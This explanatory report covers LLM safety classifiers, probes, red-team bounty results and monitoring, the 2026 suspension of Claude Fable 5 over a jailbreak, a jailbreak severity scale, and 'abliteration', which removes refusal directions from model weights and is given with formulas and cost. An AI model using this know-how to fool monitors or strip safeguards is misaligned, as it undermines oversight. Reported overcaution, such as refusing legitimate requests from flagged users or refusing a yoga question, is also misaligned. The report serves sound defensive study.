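Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight target questions past the older pair of classifiers and past the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair, or 0.01871 per thousand, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand. Four of the attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one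 attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

These rates are based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The explanation of why it should work better is convincing, but this comparison alone is weak evidence that it does.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

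### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges are obviously harmless, so a deployer can save money with a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm at this stage only leads to a second look. The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + f × c₂,

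where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large classifiers and f is the share of traffic passed on. In Anthropic's version the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With c₂ = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the large classifier on everything.

This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, better-optimised large classifier contributed more to the saving than the cascade did, reducing compute threefold by itself.

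In a cascade, unlike with separate input and output filters, an attack succeeds if either classifier misses it, because the large classifier receives only what the small one flags. If the small classifier flags 98% of attacks and the large one 95%, the cascade catches at most 95%, and about 93% if their mistakes are independent. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collection.

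Red-teamers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, or 0.00878 per thousand. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty programme missed existing weaknesses, so its failure to produce a universal jailbreak is limited evidence that the system is secure.

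### Reading the model's activations

Even a small classifier has to process every exchange from the beginning. The protected model has already processed it, and a linear probe reuses the activations. At each token the probe computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b, and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability of harm. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model, because versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

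A single odd token could give a very high score and stop a harmless reply. In training, the team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

Sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose that 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10. The token that scores 10 would alone give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −1.25, which gives 22%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. On live traffic, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the service has to store only one number between tokens.

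Training has a further difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Take two conversations with the detective-novel chatbot that begin with the same questions about the history of crime fiction, only one of which goes on to reveal the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to

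exp(Sₜ / τ),

where a smaller τ concentrates more of the weight on the highest scores. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and the spoiler as harmful. If the probe gives a high score in a harmless conversation, the penalty is large. This is appropriate, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

The probe takes very little computation to run. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters uses eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

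In about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. That rate was lower than for the cascade's small classifier and almost as low as for its large one, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier gave the best results. Xin and colleagues' figures had shown how much protection is lost when two checks make the same mistakes. The probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's were, so this combination caught more.

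Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. The test on stored exchanges can't settle this, because the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to fool a probe. A probe is also fitted to one model and may not work if someone alters that model.

### The complete system

The final version runs a probe before the large classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

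The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The compute figures are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
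| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Their one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, and no attack got answers to all eight questions.

The clearest improvement is in compute. The original filters added almost a quarter to the compute needed to run a model, and the new ones add about 1%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured its false alarms on live traffic, it flagged 0.073%. The final system flags 0.05%, which is about a third less, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different filter and a small sample of conversations.

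The evidence on robustness is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and given the red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But it replaced half of the target questions at the same time, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

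### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Take the service from the first section again, with 100 attacks in a million exchanges and a filter that catches 95% of them, but suppose that the filter wrongly flags only 0.05% of everything else instead of 1%. The expected numbers are

0.95 × 100 = 95 true flags, and 0.0005 × 999,900 ≈ 500 false ones.

About 16% of the flagged exchanges are now attacks, up from less than 1%. A false positive rate of 0.38% would produce about 3,800 false flags.

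These figures are assumptions, and the detection rate is probably the least realistic. The 95% comes from automated attacks on the first generation, and a skilled attacker who adapts to the filter would get through more often. The 0.05% may be slightly too high, because Anthropic's system flagged that share of all traffic, and some of what it flagged might have been real attacks.

When a classifier raises five false flags for every true one, a deployer can reasonably block a flagged reply, since a harmless user loses only one answer. Closing an account over a single flag would usually punish a harmless user.

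### The trail that a search leaves

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence, and an attacker who searches for a new prompt on a well-defended service will usually be flagged many times. The red-teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour on the final system, so the 30 hours spent finding its one high-risk vulnerability would have meant about 3,400 attempts at that rate.

Cunningham and colleagues used this trail to decide which queries to count in their bounty programme. Some participants might have been using the programme for purposes other than red-teaming, so the team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That threshold is 100 times the rate at which the final system flagged ordinary traffic. At these rates, a user who made 3,400 attempts would collect 170 flags at the threshold, compared with about two for an ordinary user who sent as many messages.

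Account-level monitoring adds up flags like these. False flags fall more heavily on some users than on others, although the arithmetic is based on an even spread. A toxicologist may set off the filter every day, so a high count is a good reason to have a person review the account, but not to close it automatically.

A deployer can also adjust its safeguards to the risk a user appears to pose. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher-risk, and it has made its filters better at using information from earlier conversations. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, including some requests with legitimate uses.

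The best evidence that such monitoring is necessary comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using hundreds of thousands of queries to each. The institute ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. It recommends that deployers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a filter that judges one interaction at a time may not be enough. Monitoring across all traffic could also reveal an attack spread over several accounts.

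An attacker who already has a working prompt leaves little evidence, so the deployer has to learn about the prompt in some other way, such as by paying people who report working jailbreaks.

### Expert time as a measure of progress

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains the rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours that Davies described. These are the times the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first system quickly because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, which took about 40 times as long.

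The comparison covers one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it shows what a developer can achieve rather than how much the industry has improved. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Its own universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so they evidently avoid most of the capability loss that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

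Seven hours is also not directly comparable with the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme. The institute's testers are specialists. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them inside information, as it did for GPT-5.6, and switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. An outsider would need longer than these testers did, and a novice would need much longer.

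The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. More capable models were not generally more robust, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition. A probe may help when a model understands a language or code that a weaker filter does not, because the probe reads the model's own activations.

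### Newer models and changing thresholds

OpenAI's more recent gains come partly from the model itself. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. In November, Gray Swan measured low success rates for attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits this trend, though the test was different.

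Anthropic's recent changes show how much a classifier's effect on users depends on how strictly the deployer sets it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and sent blocked queries to a less capable model. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because it is an upper limit, a session can contain many queries, and the new safeguards also covered cybersecurity.

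In August Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). FAR.AI tested the model in July, when the filters stopped every plain biology request, so its result applies to a stricter service than the one users have had since.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model for approved users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This lets Anthropic keep the filters strict for the general public without shutting out every researcher whose work would trigger them.

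## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a prompt attack on Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic took it offline for everyone, trained a new classifier to block the attack, and restored access on July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure its severity.

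### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given the public access to that ability.

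Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), who was running a script to check whether Fable 5 still responded, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

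The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Americans could legally have continued to use both. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. An official added that other available models did not pose the same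 threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

Nolan, citing a Semafor report, also describes a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The Semafor report cited unnamed sources and did not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and it argued in the statement that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.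 It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's findings included one case in which Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

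Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that these answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It shows less about what the same technique might have obtained on harder targets. A weaker model can match a stronger one on an easy vulnerability and fail on a difficult one, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that the technique was narrow. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has an interest in that conclusion. The government published no evidence that the technique could obtain more than these answers.

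An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also made the decision harder to interpret. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the export controls were connected to that dispute.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new version of the safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

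The 99% figure applies to a known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one or a version altered to evade it. An attacker who repeated the original technique 100 times might still get through about once, although Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

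The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

Fable 5 was already blocking many harmless requests before the repair because Anthropic had launched it with an unusually large "safety margin". The margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks in case some are not. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

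| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
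| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A simplified example shows how the margin weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger and blocks any that score 30 or more, and harmful requests normally score at least 60. A disguise that lowers the score by 25 points will get a request through if it normally scores 50, but a harmful request that normally scores 60 will still score 35 and be blocked. If the threshold were 50, the same disguise would let through harmful requests that normally score up to 74.

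Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only lets through requests in the margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which obtain some specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. The exploit in Amazon's report does not fit this category well, because Anthropic's rules list exploit development as high-risk. The filter seems to have missed something it was supposed to block, even though the result was of little use to an attacker.

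The large margin inconvenienced users from the first day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks caused the service to switch the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic can shrink the margin, as it did for biology in August.

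### What Anthropic could do because it ran the model

Anthropic could respond in these ways because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. It could install a new classifier for every user at once. It could also withdraw the model within five hours of receiving the directive, whereas no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

Hosting also helps a deployer detect attacks. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks and look for misuse. But the government learned of this jailbreak from Amazon rather than from Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it would staff its main reporting channels around the clock.

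The same control made the shutdown disruptive. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Several European politicians concluded that their countries should not rely on AI systems that a foreign government could switch off.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's July test, so that result applies to the repaired service.

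Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks. In late June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of approval should not become the long-term default.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

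Anthropic argued that the dispute had exposed the lack of a common standard for deciding which jailbreaks developers should treat as urgent and when governments should intervene. The company began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
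|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Output that existing tools can already provide |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | One prompt that works on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
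| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much the output helps someone who knows cybersecurity, while the third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which answers work.

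Let G, B, W and D be the four scores. If G = 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. Otherwise the sum

S = G + B + W + D

determines an initial level. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might do so if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

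Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of a database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating can change over time. Log4Shell is a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and it became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large because the attacker would have learned of a serious flaw that defenders didn't know about. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated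 CJS-0.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would also be CJS-0, because other models could produce the same results. The two sides would probably have scored capability gain differently, so the scale would not have settled their dispute. But using it might have focused them on whether the technique could find vulnerabilities that other models could not, which they could test.

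The scale measures the risk that a jailbreak adds to what public tools already make possible. As those tools become more dangerous, a jailbreak that adds nothing to them gets a lower rating, even though it could help cause just as much harm. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that the capability is safe.

### Criticism and adoption

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, welcomed the four criteria but objected that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is the same. The newsletter compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations often used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or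 whether an attacker can reach the affected system. A developer assessing a new jailbreak can't know every customer's circumstances, so deployers would have to adjust for those circumstances themselves, and the newsletter expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

The newsletter also questions whether AI companies should control a scale that rates failures of their own products. Its author would prefer control by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project.

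Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but raise a similar objection. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate severity. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but a developer could still choose low scores at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, and eventually a third-party organisation to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company.

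They also praise the terms of Anthropic's new reporting programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme is unpaid and covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks still forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after they are fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown rather than to the relative severity of the risks.

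In late November, Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft. Earlier that month, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed another rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The earlier CJS draft probably influenced the proposal, because these grades closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes and all four companies named as drafting the CJS scale belong to the forum.

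## Removing refusal from a model's activations

Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can instead leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the best-known attack of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a pattern in chat models' activations that was present when the models refused, and removing it stopped most refusals.

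### A direction that stands for refusal

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the list has 5,120 numbers, so it defines a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points separately for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtracted to get an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. The topics of individual requests mostly cancel out in the averages, leaving what the harmful requests have in common, including that the model is about to refuse them.

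Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose the harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). For any activation x, the dot product r · x measures how far x extends along r. To remove that part, one subtracts it:

x′ = x − r(r · x).

If x = (5, 2), then r · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and

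x′ = (5 − 2.76, 2 − 3.68) = (2.24, −1.68).

The new activation has no component along r, because 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Its components at right angles to r are unchanged. When the software removes the component along r throughout the computation, the model can't represent anything along r, but it keeps all other dimensions.

### What happened when the direction was removed

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and a safety classifier rated many of the answers unsafe.

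Damaging a model in some other way might also stop it from refusing, so the team also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (4, 5), where the harmful average was. The models began to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

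The next table gives the share of 159 harmful requests that got a harmful answer in a separate test. For comparison, it includes GCG with a new suffix optimised for each request.

| Model | Plain request, unmodified model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
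| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

The attack mostly failed when Llama 2 used its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The prompt's wording doesn't seem to fully explain this, because further tests suggested that the two model families also respond differently to system prompts in general. The system prompt offers little protection in practice, since anyone who can change a model's activations can also delete its system prompt.

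The models lost very little ability. Without refusal, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so refusing may sometimes have helped the original models.

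Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and cautioned that the "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger, which the model then responds to by refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This would help defenders who read activations with a probe, if they control the computer the model runs on.

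### Writing the removal into the weights

The software doesn't have to repeat the subtraction every time the model runs. A model's activations are the sum of its parts' contributions, so if no contribution has a component along r, the sum has none either.

Suppose two parts of the model contribute (3, 1) and (2, 1), which add up to the (5, 2) of the example. Removing r from each gives (1.44, −1.08) and (0.8, −0.6), which add up to (2.24, −1.68), the same result as removing r from the total. Each part computes its contribution by multiplying its input by a table of weights, so r can be removed from the table in advance. The part's contributions then never contain r, whatever the input. Arditi and colleagues proved that changing the weights is equivalent to removing r from the activations, so the results above hold for both methods. They estimate that the edit costs less than $5 in computing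 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

The permanent version matters more in practice because it produces an ordinary set of weights that people can copy, share and run in standard software without special knowledge. People commonly call this edit "abliteration", and Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that many edited models are publicly available.

### Prompt attacks act on the same direction

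The refusal direction also helps explain some attacks that only change the text. Arditi and colleagues compared an optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B with random suffixes of the same length. Harmful requests normally produced activations far along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. Adding the optimised suffix made the activations look much like those for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the words of the request, but with the optimised suffix they drew mainly on the suffix. The comparison covered only one optimised suffix on one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

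Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found a related effect with ordinary system prompts. They wrote jailbreaks for seven open-weight models, then used system prompts to give each model several personalities and sent the same jailbreaks again. None of the personalities made the models comply with plain harmful requests. But in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful. At the extreme, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. A personality could also make a jailbreak less successful, and one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. How far the activations extended along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work.

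Prompt attackers therefore seem to be suppressing the same refusal activations that an attacker with access to the model's internals can remove directly. They have to find words that have this effect, and a change of system prompt can stop those words from working or make them work better.

### More than one direction

Later studies have disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found up to five directions at right angles to one another such that any positive mixture of them also controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

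Directions at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When the team removed one at an early layer, another often weakened at later layers, because the processing in between mixes them. The team therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this test. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction obtained from averages. This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has several causes in this model.

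Models decline harmful requests, impossible tasks, questions with missing information and questions that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

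Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, each made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed in style. One direction produced confused replies, another produced legal and moral objections, and another produced replies pointing out that the model wasn't human.

Removing directions gave different results. On Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals across the whole test set, while removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. The figures were 39% and 70% on Llama 3 8B, and 74% and 87% on an older Qwen model. Removing the general safety direction stopped only 2% of Gemma's refusals in the mixed test, although many of the requests were about safety. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding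 that removing that direction sharply reduced safety refusals.

The mixed direction is still only one direction. Refusal can have a complicated structure whose parts share enough that subtracting a single direction disables most of it. Complexity alone therefore doesn't protect a model, because an attacker doesn't need to map the whole structure.

### Training meant to spread refusal more widely

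If refusal is easy to remove because it is concentrated, training might spread it across more of the network. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals were the problem. They trained three small models to give longer responses that first describe the topic neutrally, then refuse, then explain the ethical reasons. Before attacking the trained models, they calculated new refusal directions for them, as a real attacker would.

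| Model | Ordinary refusals: before and after removal | Extended refusals: before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The figures are shares of harmful requests refused. Removing the direction damaged the trained models more than the ordinary ones. The trained Llama 2's MMLU score dropped from 46.4% to 41.8%, and only 89% of its replies were coherent, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. This damage makes the attack less useful, but it also means that some of the remaining "refusals" may have been incoherent answers that the judge rated safe.

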